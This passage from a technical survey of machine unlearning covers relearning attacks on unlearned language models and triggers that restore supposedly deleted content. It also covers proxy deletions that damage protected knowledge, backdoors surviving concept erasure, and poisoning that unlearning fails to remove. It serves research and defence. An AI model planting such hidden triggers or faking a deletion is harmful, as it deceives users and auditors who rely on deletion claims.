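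If the provider accepts the records and retrains from scratch, the training set is the same as before the deletion, so the new model will be like the original. To block the upload, the provider would need a record of what it has deleted, such as a digital fingerprint of each file. An exact fingerprint would miss altered copies, and even the feature-based filter in Ye and colleagues' tests missed about half of them. The provider would also need a rule for contributors who change their minds and want their data included again.

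Re-uploading could let an attacker switch off a deletion-activated backdoor. The attacker would delete the camouflage samples, use the trigger and then submit the camouflage again before an audit. If the service fully retrains the model, the camouflage should hide the backdoor about as well as it did at first. The outcome is harder to predict if the service only updates the model, because the backdoor may have become stronger in the meantime and the new camouflage would have less time to suppress it.

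To test re-uploading properly, a researcher would add the deleted records to both an unlearned model and the retrained reference model, then continue training both on the same stream of new data. Any difference in how fast the two models recovered would show what the unlearning had failed to remove. A second pair of models, trained on the same stream without the deleted records, would show how much of the recovery happens without them.

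## Experiments on language and image-generation models

Relearning has become a common test of unlearning in language models, where the material to forget is often a fact, a person or a whole book rather than a single record. A fact can appear in thousands of documents in different words, so a provider may be unable to list everything that belongs in the forget set. Retraining a large model without those documents usually costs too much, so researchers have no reference model for comparison.

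TOFU, the collection of questions about 200 invented authors, avoids both problems. Because the authors are invented, a pretrained model should contain no information about them. Researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on all 4,000 questions and answers, 20 per author, and then use an unlearning method to remove what it learned about some of the authors. They fine-tune another copy on only the remaining authors and use it as the reference. Repeating the fine-tuning takes little compute, but TOFU tests only the removal of information that the model learned after pretraining, from a small and uniform data set. Information from pretraining may well be harder to remove.

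### Scores instead of class labels

An attack success rate for written answers needs a score and a cut-off above which an answer counts as a leak, as in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) add an instruction, such as not to apologise, to each question about a forgotten author. They count an answer as a leak if its ROUGE-L score against the true answer is above 0.5. ROUGE-L measures overlap by the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

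If the true answer is "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa" and the model gives the same sentence with a different two-word name, five of the seven words match. The score is then 0.71, and the wrong answer counts as a leak. Checking only for the name would avoid this.

The reference model shows how large the effect can be. The averages below are for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, when the forget set is a tenth of the authors. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a widely used unlearning method that minimises

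$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big),$$

where $r$ is the probability of the forgotten answer under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, and $\beta$ sets how smoothly the loss changes. The loss approaches zero as $r$ does, so NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, which has no such limit.

| Model | Utility | Probability of forgotten answers | ROUGE-L on forgotten answers | Combined score |
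|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| NPO | 0.393 | 0.213 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of three numbers: utility, and one minus each of the other two values. The reference model never saw the forgotten authors, but its ROUGE-L is 0.379, probably because the answers repeat much of the question. BLADE's values are far lower because it trains the model to be uncertain about every word of a forgotten answer. The combined score rewards a model for forgetting more than retraining would make it forget, so BLADE scores higher than the reference, which is by definition what unlearning should produce.

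### Relearning from harmless text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu and colleagues drew attention to "benign relearning", in which an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless text that does not contain the forgotten content. In an example recounted in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, they made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel and then fine-tuned it on machine-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions gave only general facts, such as a date of birth, but the model reproduced the passage afterwards. The exact wording could hardly have come from the descriptions, so it must still have been in the model's parameters.

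An obvious explanation is that text on the same topic as the forgotten material helps the model recover it. BLUR, a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, supports this. It compares fine-tuning texts of high, medium and low relevance, and finds that more relevant texts restore more of the forgotten material.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of that pattern to the design of the test. BLUR's texts differ in length, and the model trains on each for one full pass. With 16 examples per update, a set of 320 examples gives 20 updates and a set of 32 gives two, so a longer text has more updates in which to undo the unlearning, whatever its topic. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement at the end can miss the peak.

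When the study gave every text the same number of updates and took the best score along the way, relevant text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter test, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" restored about as much unlearned knowledge as text about Harry Potter. However, taking the best score favours the attacker, who in practice may not know which step gave the right answer.

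#### Shared form and shared topic

The main experiment tests the effects of topic and sentence structure separately. Llama-2-7b-chat is fine-tuned on all of TOFU and then unlearns ten authors. The target questions ask for an author's full name. One relearning set contains other questions about the same authors, and the other contains questions asking for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember.

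The study measures similarity of form by counting the single-character edits $d(s_1, s_2)$ needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

Identical sentences score 1. "Cat" and "cart" score 0.75, because one edit separates them and the longer word has four letters.

| Data | What the question asks | Average similarity to target |
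|---|---|---|
| Target | The full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date | Not applicable |
| Same topic | The birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti | 0.2349 |
| Same form | The full name of an author born in Taipei on a given date | 0.4513 |

An attempt succeeds if the answer contains the forgotten author's exact full name. The study calls the share of successful attempts the relearn success rate, which is an attack success rate with a strict criterion.

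For all three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB), training on same-form questions recovered more names than training on same-topic questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form set recovered names within a few updates, while the same-topic set recovered none even after long training. SCRUB, which alternates between forgetting and protecting the remaining knowledge, suppressed the names soonest but was also the easiest to reverse, and the same-form set restored all of them.

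The same-topic set contains the missing names, which makes the contrast between the two sets stronger than it looks. It includes the answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is the target fact reversed. A reference model might learn the name from that sentence, so recovery with this set would be weak evidence of a failed deletion. The same-form set has nothing about the forgotten authors, so if a model outputs their names after training on it, the names were almost certainly in its parameters already.

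#### Why the form matters

The study explains the effect by dividing each answer into template words, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, such as the name itself. During unlearning it tracks

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{\text{average loss on template words}}{\text{average loss on keywords}}.$$

The ratio rises steadily, so unlearning suppresses the template more than the name. This makes sense if many forgotten answers share one template, because unlearning each answer makes the same phrase less likely, while each name appears in few answers. Training on the names of other authors restores the template, and the model then produces the forgotten name.

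Measurements inside the unlearned model support this explanation. Same-form questions produce internal values and training gradients much closer to those of the target questions than same-topic questions do. A training step on same-form questions is therefore similar to a step on the forgotten data.

It is less clear that form also explains the Harry Potter result. The study points out that the filler text is about as similar to the target questions (0.1818) as the relevant text is (0.1894), but any two unrelated sentences might score this low. A simpler explanation is that the unlearning was so shallow that almost any further training disturbed it.

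#### Varying the forgotten questions

The proposed remedy is to paraphrase the questions before unlearning, so that they no longer share one template. Paraphrasing with GPT-4o lowered the similarity between the target and same-form questions from 0.4513 to 0.2241. With gradient ascent on the paraphrased questions, no names reappeared after 50 unlearning steps. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with a ROUGE-L of 0.41 on the retained authors, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions.

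The value of 0.10 means that the original procedure had badly damaged the model, so the experiment compares a better method with a rather poor one. Paraphrasing also makes the model forget in fewer steps, so after an equal number of steps the model trained on paraphrases has forgotten more, which may explain some of its resistance. Comparing the two models at the same level of forgetting would separate the effect of paraphrasing from the effect of forgetting more.

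A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could block training data that mentions a person the model was made to forget, but it could hardly block every question asking for a person's name. The study also finds that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, restores forgotten answers faster than training the whole model. Models trained to refuse a question are even more vulnerable, because refusal training isn't designed to remove the answer.

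### Relearning from part of the forget set

Another kind of attacker has some of the forgotten data and wants the rest. Deeb and Roger proposed a test for this in 2024, and Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use it to compare methods. They divide the forget set into a training part $T$ with 80% of the questions and a held-out part $H$ with 20%, chosen so that the answers in one part reveal as little as possible about those in the other. The model unlearns both parts and then trains on $T$ again. If $f_T$ is the resulting model,

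$$\text{relearn accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(x,y) \in H} \mathbb{1}\big[f_T(x) = y\big].$$

The split between $T$ and $H$ partly makes up for the missing reference model. A model that had never learned the answers in $H$ should gain little from training on $T$, so its accuracy on $H$ should stay near what guessing would give. Its guesses may still be better than chance, since general knowledge of history can rule out unlikely dates.

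Years, one of the benchmarks, tests knowledge of when events of the twentieth century took place. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 68.4% of the questions correctly before unlearning and scored 65.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Xiao and colleagues start from two unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's internal values for forgotten text towards a random vector, and MLP Breaking makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike the original outputs as possible. They add CIR, an existing technique that filters the training gradients, and their own method, MCU. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the rise during relearning divided by the fall during unlearning.

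| Method | MMLU | Accuracy after unlearning | Relearn accuracy | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 56.8% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 88% |
| RMU + MCU | 52.0% | 30.8% | 54.9% | 64% |
| RMU + CIR | 57.1% | 30.7% | 37.4% | 18% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 57.2% | 31.7% | 33.7% | 5% |
| MLP Breaking | 60.8% | 27.0% | 51.5% | 59% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 61.5% | 29.0% | 49.5% | 52% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.6% | 32.7% | 39.4% | 19% |
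| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 63.8% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 12% |

Before the attack, all eight models seem to have unlearned most of the dates, with accuracies between 25.9% and 33.0%. After the attack, accuracies ranged from 30.9% to 64.3%, so a test without relearning would not have shown most of the difference between the models. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU helps most when combined with CIR. With RMU alone, MCU lowered relearn accuracy by 9.4 points but also lowered general knowledge by 4.8 points.

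Small differences in accuracy before relearning still affect accuracy afterward. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered relearn accuracy by 8.5 points, but accuracy before relearning was already 6.8 points lower, so only 1.7 points reflect a smaller rebound.

If each correct answer counts as a success, relearn accuracy is itself an attack success rate (ASR), but a model that only guesses would also have some successes. Alternatively, an attack on a model can count as a single success if it recovers at least half of the lost accuracy. By that rule, the attack succeeds against the four models without CIR and fails against the four with it. The ASR would then be the share of successful attacks over repeated unlearning runs, and one run per method is too few to estimate it reliably.

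#### Changes that relearning reverses easily

Xiao and colleagues attribute the fragility of unlearning to the directions in which it moves the model's internal values. They use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these values vary most across the forgotten text, and a few dominant components account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes the model along these components, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components are harder to reverse.

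Their simplified theory, which treats the model as nearly linear in its parameters, predicts that after $t$ steps of relearning the share of the change reversed along component $k$ is roughly

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma_k^2$ is 1 for a dominant component and 0.01 for a minor one, three steps reverse 95% of the change along the dominant component and 3% along the minor one. MCU therefore removes the dominant components from the internal values before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the minor ones.

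By the same formula, 300 steps would reverse 95% of the change along the minor component too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen in practice, because the training signals along minor components differ from one example to the next and largely cancel out. If they did not cancel out, the method would only slow the attack.

#### A control that never learned the data

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) test relearning by unlearning 10% of TOFU and then fine-tuning on a random tenth of the deleted data, which is 40 questions, or 1% of TOFU. Their control is a model trained only on the retained authors.

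They measure recovery by extraction strength, which is high if a short opening of an answer is enough for the model to complete it. In its usual form, for an answer of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words),

$$\text{extraction strength} = 1 - \frac{k}{n},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model produces the rest exactly. If a model needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. If it needs 18, the value is 0.10. Even a model that knows nothing about the author can often finish the last few words.

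An average doesn't show how the scores are distributed. An average of 0.10 could mean that every answer scores 0.10, so nothing of interest leaks, or that one answer in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, the ASR would be 0% in the first case and 10% in the second. A less arbitrary cut-off would be the score that only 5% of the control's answers exceed after the same fine-tuning. An ASR well above 5% for the unlearned model would then point to leftover knowledge.

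Choi and colleagues change how unlearning updates the parameters. Common optimisers adjust each number in a weight matrix separately, while theirs treats the matrix as a whole. They decompose its gradient as $G = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction in the gradient, and update the weights by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{\top}.$$

Leaving out $\Sigma$ makes the step in weak directions as large as the step in strong ones. This may help for a reason similar to the one Xiao and colleagues propose, since both methods move some of the change away from the dominant directions. However, the directions differ because one method works on gradients and the other on the model's internal values.

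The control's extraction strength stayed low throughout relearning, so training on 40 questions about the deleted authors is not enough to teach a model the other answers. For each of three unlearning objectives (NPO, RMU and a variant of gradient ascent), the spectral version ended with a lower extraction strength than the ordinary version. Spectral NPO stayed close to the control. Ordinary RMU rebounded sharply, much as it did in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

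Before relearning, the choice of update made little difference for NPO. On the larger of two models, the overall score was 0.72 with the ordinary update and 0.73 with the best spectral one, compared with 0.74 for the control. The formal limit on excess relearning applies only to methods with a certificate, which none of these has, so a control like this is probably the best standard available.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that BLADE's performance also degrades if an attacker fine-tunes the model on the original forget data. They suspect that BLADE changes the model only just enough to hide the answers. Because the attacker supplies the deleted answers, BLADE can be shown to have left some of that information behind only if the model relearns them faster than the reference model does.

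Several of these studies also use benchmarks of hazardous knowledge, where further training likewise restored much of what models seemed to have forgotten.

### Hidden triggers in unlearned models

In the relearning attacks, the provider tries to remove the data, and a separate attacker acts later. *Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a provider who is the attacker. For example, a company could take an openly available language model, claim to have removed a copyrighted book from it, and release a version that answers questions about the book only if the user includes a secret phrase. Anyone who tested the model without the phrase would conclude that the deletion had worked.

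The attacker wants the model to meet three conditions. It should appear to have forgotten the book when the trigger is absent, answer as the original model did when the trigger is present, and remain useful for everything else. To achieve this, the attacker takes some questions from the forget set, adds the trigger, and pairs them with their correct answers. These triggered questions form $D_p$. Unlearning then minimises

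$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r \cup D_p),$$

where $\ell_f$ rewards forgetting, $\ell_r$ rewards correct answers and $\gamma$ balances the two. The only change from ordinary unlearning is that the triggered questions join the data the model must keep. The trigger can be an innocuous remark, such as a statement of the current year.

Planting a backdoor in a language model is harder than planting one in an image classifier, because the two kinds of training example are nearly identical. The model has to unlearn the answer to a question but still give it when the question includes a few extra words.

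#### Where the trigger goes

Shang and colleagues tested the attack with NPO and RMU on two benchmarks. One is MUSE-Books, which tests whether a model has forgotten the Harry Potter books by measuring both its knowledge of their content and its ability to continue passages word for word. In the main comparison on MUSE-Books, they used NPO on the seven-billion-parameter model ICLM-7B and added the trigger to a tenth of the forget set, placing it before the question, in the middle of it or at its end.

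| Position of trigger | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | Close to a normally unlearned model | Recovers the forgotten answers best |
| In the middle or at the end | Not the main problem | Recovers much less |

Only a trigger placed before the question came close to meeting all three conditions. Shang and colleagues report that a further adjustment to training makes the model indistinguishable from a normally unlearned one until the trigger appears.

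To turn these results into an ASR, a researcher would take the share of triggered questions that the model answers correctly and subtract the share that a normally unlearned model answers correctly with the same trigger. This baseline is not zero. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested a different model on MUSE-Books, even the retrained reference scored 0.303 for knowledge of the books. The choice of questions also matters. If the trigger restored only answers from the poisoned tenth, the model would have kept just those answers. Restoring the others as well would be more serious, because the trigger would be switching off the forgetting itself.

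#### Attention sinks

Shang and colleagues explain the effect of position by attention sinks. A language model processes each token by combining information from the tokens before it. At position $i$, one attention unit computes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is the information that token $j$ supplies and the weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much of it position $i$ takes. In many models, the first few tokens get much larger weights than the rest, whatever they say. Such tokens are attention sinks. A trigger placed among them affects almost everything that follows.

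To check this, Shang and colleagues averaged the attention weights over 256 questions from the forget set, with and without the trigger. In the backdoored model, attention to a trigger at the start rose markedly, much more than in the original model. A trigger in the middle changed the weights far less.

In the formula, a sink's influence depends on the size of $v_j$ as well as on its weight, so to strengthen the attack, Shang and colleagues add a loss term that controls the size of these vectors for the first tokens. They report that this improves both forgetting without the trigger and recovery with it.

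The attention measurements are consistent with the sink explanation but do not prove it. Because a trigger at the start comes before the question, it can also change how the model processes every word of the question, whereas a trigger at the end can affect only the answer. A researcher could separate this effect from that of sinks by placing a long neutral passage before the trigger and the question. The trigger would still precede the whole question but would fall outside the first eight tokens, which Shang and colleagues treat as the sink region. If it worked equally well there, sinks would not be essential.

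The attack needs full control of the data, the model and the training objective, so a user who sends deletion requests to an honest provider could not carry it out. It more plausibly threatens people who download a model and rely on its publisher's claim that some material has been removed. A company that did the unlearning itself, starting from a model it trusted, would avoid this particular attack.

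### Damaging knowledge that nobody asked to delete

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that damages a model's knowledge of a target, such as a commercial brand, that the attacker has no right to have deleted. The attacker asks the provider to delete permitted entities that the model represents in a similar way, and unlearning them also damages what the model knows about the target. The attack needs no poisoned data or trigger. The provider checks only the entities named in the request and finds that the deletion worked.

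The attacker chooses these proxies by comparing the model's internal values for different names and looking for pairs whose values point in nearly the same direction in at least one layer. The names need not be related in meaning. An attacker without access to the parameters can make the comparison on a surrogate model from the same family. Li and colleagues report that the attack works across three areas of knowledge and two model families, and leaves unrelated knowledge mostly intact.

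The claim that correctly executing a request causes the harm is true only if "correctly" means following the chosen approximate method. A model retrained without the proxies would normally still contain information about the brand, because the data about it stay in the retain set. The attack therefore exploits excessive forgetting, unlike a deletion-activated backdoor, and an exact method should largely prevent it.

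The proposed defence makes the same comparison before unlearning to identify which protected entities are at risk. After unlearning, it restores them while keeping the requested entities suppressed. Li and colleagues report that this recovers most of the damaged knowledge. However, the provider has to decide in advance which entities to protect, and an attacker could target an entity that is not on the list.

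### Backdoors against concept erasure

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written prompt. Concept erasure fine-tunes such a model so that it no longer draws a particular thing, such as a celebrity's face or a living painter's style. In *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025), Grebe and colleagues study backdoors that survive concept erasure. Shang and colleagues list the work among attacks whose backdoors survive deletion, but they describe these attacks as limited to non-generative models, even though this one targets image generators.

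The idea resembles *Forgetting to Forget*, except that the attacker acts before the unlearning and the provider can be honest. Suppose an attacker trains a model to associate a meaningless phrase with a painter's style and then publishes it. A company downloads the model and erases the style by changing how the model responds to the painter's name. If the phrase triggers the style independently of the name, it may still work after the erasure. The company would test the model with the name and find nothing wrong.

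To measure attack success, researchers usually use another model to classify whether each picture shows the erased concept. The classifier's errors could matter more for styles, which are harder to identify than faces, so researchers would need to run the same prompts on an erased model without a backdoor for comparison.

The company could also test whether further training brings the style back, but a trigger that works immediately is more direct evidence that the model can still produce it.

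## Experiments on whether backdoors survive unlearning

Researchers may plant a backdoor, unlearn the samples that carry it, and then try the trigger to find out whether a model owner can repair a model that an attacker has poisoned. They may also use this procedure to check whether a provider has carried out a deletion request, in which case the backdoor is harmless and marks one contributor's records.

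In both cases the forget set should contain every sample with the trigger, so a high attack success rate (ASR) after unlearning suggests that the deletion failed, whereas with camouflage it suggests that the attack succeeded. A contributor who planted the trigger can test the model at any time, but an owner who has found some suspicious samples may not know the trigger and so may be unable to measure the ASR.

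### Checking a deletion with a planted backdoor

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, used planted backdoors in a statistical test of whether a company has deleted a user's data. The company trains a model on data from many users and answers queries with it. A user who wants to be able to check a later deletion picks a private trigger and a target label at random. She adds the trigger to part of her data, gives those samples the target label and uploads everything. Later she asks the company to delete her data, then sends the model $n$ new inputs with her trigger.

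The null hypothesis is that the company has deleted her data, and the alternative is that it has not. Let $X$ be the number of queries that return her target label. She concludes that the company ignored her request if $X$ reaches a threshold $t$, so she can make two kinds of error:

$$\alpha = P(X \ge t \mid \text{deleted}), \qquad \beta = P(X < t \mid \text{not deleted}).$$

The false-alarm chance $\alpha$ is the chance of accusing an honest company, and the miss chance $\beta$ is the chance of clearing a dishonest one. Let $q$ be the chance that a single query succeeds if the company deleted the data, and $p$ the chance if it did not. If the queries are independent, $X$ follows a binomial distribution and

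$$\alpha = \sum_{k=t}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For example, with 20 queries, $q = 0.1$, $p = 0.9$ and a threshold of 10, the false-alarm chance is about 7 in a million and the miss chance is about 7 in ten million. If the user counted exactly ten successes as a sign of deletion, the two figures would swap. The user needs only these 20 queries and no access to the model's parameters.

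Such tiny error rates depend on knowing $p$ and $q$. The next table keeps the same 20 queries and threshold but varies the true chance that a query succeeds.

| Chance that one query succeeds | Chance that the user concludes "not deleted" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 58.8% |
| 0.7 | 98.3% |
| 0.9 | 99.99993% |

If the trigger fools clean models 30% of the time, about one honest company in 21 faces a false accusation. If the backdoor works only half of the time on a model that still contains the data, the test misses 41% of ignored deletion requests. A user who knew this could lower the threshold to 6. With $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$, the chance of a false alarm would then be 1.1% and the chance of a miss 2.1%, which may be enough to justify a complaint but perhaps not a lawsuit.

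Sommer and colleagues suggest two ways to estimate $q$. The user can test her trigger on the model before uploading any data, or test a second trigger that she never used. To estimate $p$, she can test her trigger after training and before requesting deletion. A copy of her triggered samples elsewhere in the training data would preserve the backdoor after an honest deletion, as in the duplication experiments, and neither estimate accounts for this.

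The queries may also not be independent. Twenty nearly identical pictures amount to little more than one query, which puts the false-alarm chance close to 10%. Even with varied pictures, the results can be correlated because all the queries go to the same trained model. If one retrained model in a thousand happened to respond to half of the triggered inputs, the overall false-alarm chance would rise to about 6 in 10,000, nearly a hundred times the calculated figure, and sending more queries to that model would not help.

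Sommer and colleagues brought both error rates below one in a thousand with 30 queries in experiments on four image collections and one collection of news texts. In that test, 5% of the users took part, and each altered half of their data. If all users contribute equally, 2.5% of the training data has deliberately wrong labels, though they report a minimal effect on the model's accuracy. They also tested a company that uses Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. This lowered the success rate, particularly when users had altered little of their data, but the remaining difference was large enough for a confident check.

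*TruVRF* (2024), which proposes a different way to verify deletion, is less optimistic. It predicts that defences applied during training will remove the planted backdoor. In that case $p$ falls towards $q$, and the test reports a deletion whether or not one took place. A user would notice the problem if she tried her trigger before sending the request. *TruVRF* also mentions security concerns. A provider that allows this kind of check has to accept poisoned data from strangers and has no obvious way to tell a careful user's backdoor from an attacker's.

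### Poison that remains after unlearning

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight approximate unlearning methods in the most favourable case for a model owner, where the forget set contains all the poison. None of the methods fully removed the effects of every kind of poison.

They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model with 355 million parameters in this version, to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. Each unlearning method could use up to a tenth of the computation of the original training. The methods were:

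- gradient descent, which simply continues training on the retain set;
- noisy gradient descent, which does the same with random noise in each step;
- gradient ascent on the forget set;
- NegGrad+, which combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set;
- CFk, which continues training only the last few layers;
- EUk, which retrains the last few layers from scratch;
- SCRUB, described earlier for language models;
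- SSD (selective synaptic dampening), which shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data.

#### Four kinds of poison

The targeted attack on images uses gradient matching, as *Hidden Poison* does, to make the model misclassify chosen test pictures. All the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. The backdoor in GPT-2 uses a word such as "Disney" as its trigger, and the attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's answer for reviews that contain that word. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on everything.

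Pawelczyk and colleagues introduce the remaining attack, Gaussian poisoning, as a measuring device. They add random noise $\xi$ to a training picture, keep its label and store the noise. The noise barely affects the model's accuracy, but training on the picture leaves a trace of it in the parameters. To find the trace, they compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original picture, and from it the score

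$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \|g\|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has never been influenced by $\xi$, the score follows a standard normal distribution with mean zero. In a model trained on the noisy picture the mean is above zero.

The shift is hard to detect from a single picture. If the mean score rose to, for example, 0.3, a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of unused noise patterns would catch only about 2% of the used ones. But 1.5% of CIFAR-10 is 750 pictures, and the average of 750 roughly independent scores has a standard error of about 0.04, so a shift of that size would be unmistakable. An ordinary membership inference attack made most of the eight methods look successful, while the noise test showed that traces of the data remained. The noise test also needs only one trained model, whereas the stronger membership tests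 need hundreds.

#### Results by attack and model

The experiments with targeted, backdoor and Gaussian poison used 1.5% poisoned data.

| Poison | Model | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | ResNet-18 | Gradient ascent reduced the effect; gradient descent and SCRUB did not |
| Trigger word | GPT-2 | EUk, noisy gradient descent and gradient ascent all failed |
| Gaussian | ResNet-18 | Gradient ascent reduced the effect; gradient descent generally failed |
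| Gaussian | GPT-2 | EUk and noisy gradient descent reduced the effect, SCRUB did so partly; gradient ascent did not |

A method's success on one model is therefore a poor guide to its success on another. Even on GPT-2, EUk worked when the model had a classification layer but failed when the model wrote its answer as text. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that resetting the last layers, as EUk does, badly damages the model's ability to write. Noisy gradient descent improved with more steps, but it also lowered the language model's accuracy by about 10%.

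For the indiscriminate attack, success means recovering test accuracy. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs of unlearning, averaged over eight runs.

| Model | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,000 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Gradient descent | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
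| CFk | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| EUk | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained reference | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Gradient descent recovered 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy at the smallest and largest amounts of poison. By Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, SCRUB recovered about half of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and three quarters with 1,250, although they write that it completely fails against this attack. CFk and EUk left the model worse than before. Neither method changes the earlier layers, which the poison may have damaged. Gradient ascent reduced the network to guessing under this attack, which is a reason to check accuracy wherever it appears to have removed a targeted attack.

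#### Why further training may not help

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models with a single best solution. The first is that an unlearning method with a limited number of steps may stop before the parameters have moved far enough. Using logistic regression on ResNet-18 features, they found that retraining without the poison moved the parameters much further than retraining without the same share of random clean pictures.

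The second explanation concerns direction. Suppose that the poison has moved the parameters along a direction $v$, and that the gradient $g$ on the clean data is always at right angles to $v$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$\langle \theta - \eta g,\, v \rangle = \langle \theta, v \rangle - \eta \langle g, v \rangle = \langle \theta, v \rangle,$$

and the displacement along $v$ never changes, however long the owner continues. In a linear regression experiment the clean gradients were indeed nearly at right angles to the required correction. If deep networks behave in the same way, an unlearning method has to use the poisoned samples themselves to find the way back.

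This would also help explain why gradient descent worked against indiscriminate poison but failed against targeted poison. Indiscriminate poison makes the model misclassify ordinary images, so the loss on clean data is large and training on that data tends to correct the errors. After a targeted attack, the model already classifies clean data well, so the loss is small and further training does little to change how the model classifies the one chosen image.

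The experiments gave the unlearning methods a tenth of the training compute, which is generous for a large commercial model, but some methods might succeed with more. The models tested are also small and old, and results on GPT-2 in particular are weak evidence about language models in use in 2026. An owner who wanted to rely on approximate unlearning for a larger model would still need evidence that it works there, which these experiments don't provide.

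### Cases in which unlearning removed the poison

*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, also assumes that the owner has identified all the poison. It uses ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 and compares a backdoor with label flipping, in which the attacker gives ordinary pictures wrong labels. It concludes that success varies considerably with the type of poison and the setting. $\ell_1$-sparsity, which fine-tunes the model while pushing many of its parameters towards zero, gave the best balance between forgetting and accuracy against flipped labels.

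The PGU method also could no longer maintain test accuracy when the forget set grew from 2,500 to 5,000 images with flipped labels. PGU appears to be the gradient-projection method from *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which had reported substantial recovery on the same dataset with up to half of the samples poisoned. The earlier test used a different, small network, so both results may be right, but the earlier one could easily have misled a model owner.

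Two results from 2024 show an approximate method doing better than retraining. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulates 1% of the training data and the owner finds only some of the manipulated samples. Retraining without the identified samples failed to remove the harm even when the owner had found 80% of the manipulated ones, which would leave 100 undetected in a collection of 50,000 pictures. SSD, the approximate method, removed a BadNets backdoor (the classic kind, with a fixed patch and wrong labels) when the owner had found only 10% of the poisoned samples.

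This is possible because the poisoned samples all train the model to respond to the patch in the same way. The parameters that respond to the patch in 50 known samples also respond to it in 450 unknown ones, so weakening those parameters disables the trigger everywhere. The resulting ASR is far below that of a model retrained on the remaining data, which still contain the unknown samples. The method therefore doesn't meet the formal definition of unlearning, because it doesn't reproduce the retrained model, but this is unlikely to matter to an owner who wants a clean model.

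Also in 2024, Schoepf reported that a version of SSD that is less sensitive to outliers removes more of the poison than the original and lowers accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68%.

In tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, SSD was one of the eight methods that failed to remove all the poison, even with the complete forget set. These poisons differ from a BadNets attack, which repeats one patch and one wrong label. The targeted attack computes a separate faint change for every picture, and Gaussian poisoning adds unrelated noise to each. Without a common pattern, there may be no small group of parameters for SSD to weaken.

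In federated learning, FedOSD (2024) and FedCARE (2026) also brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to that of a retrained model, and the ASR stayed low during recovery training.

### Whether a low rate flatters the method

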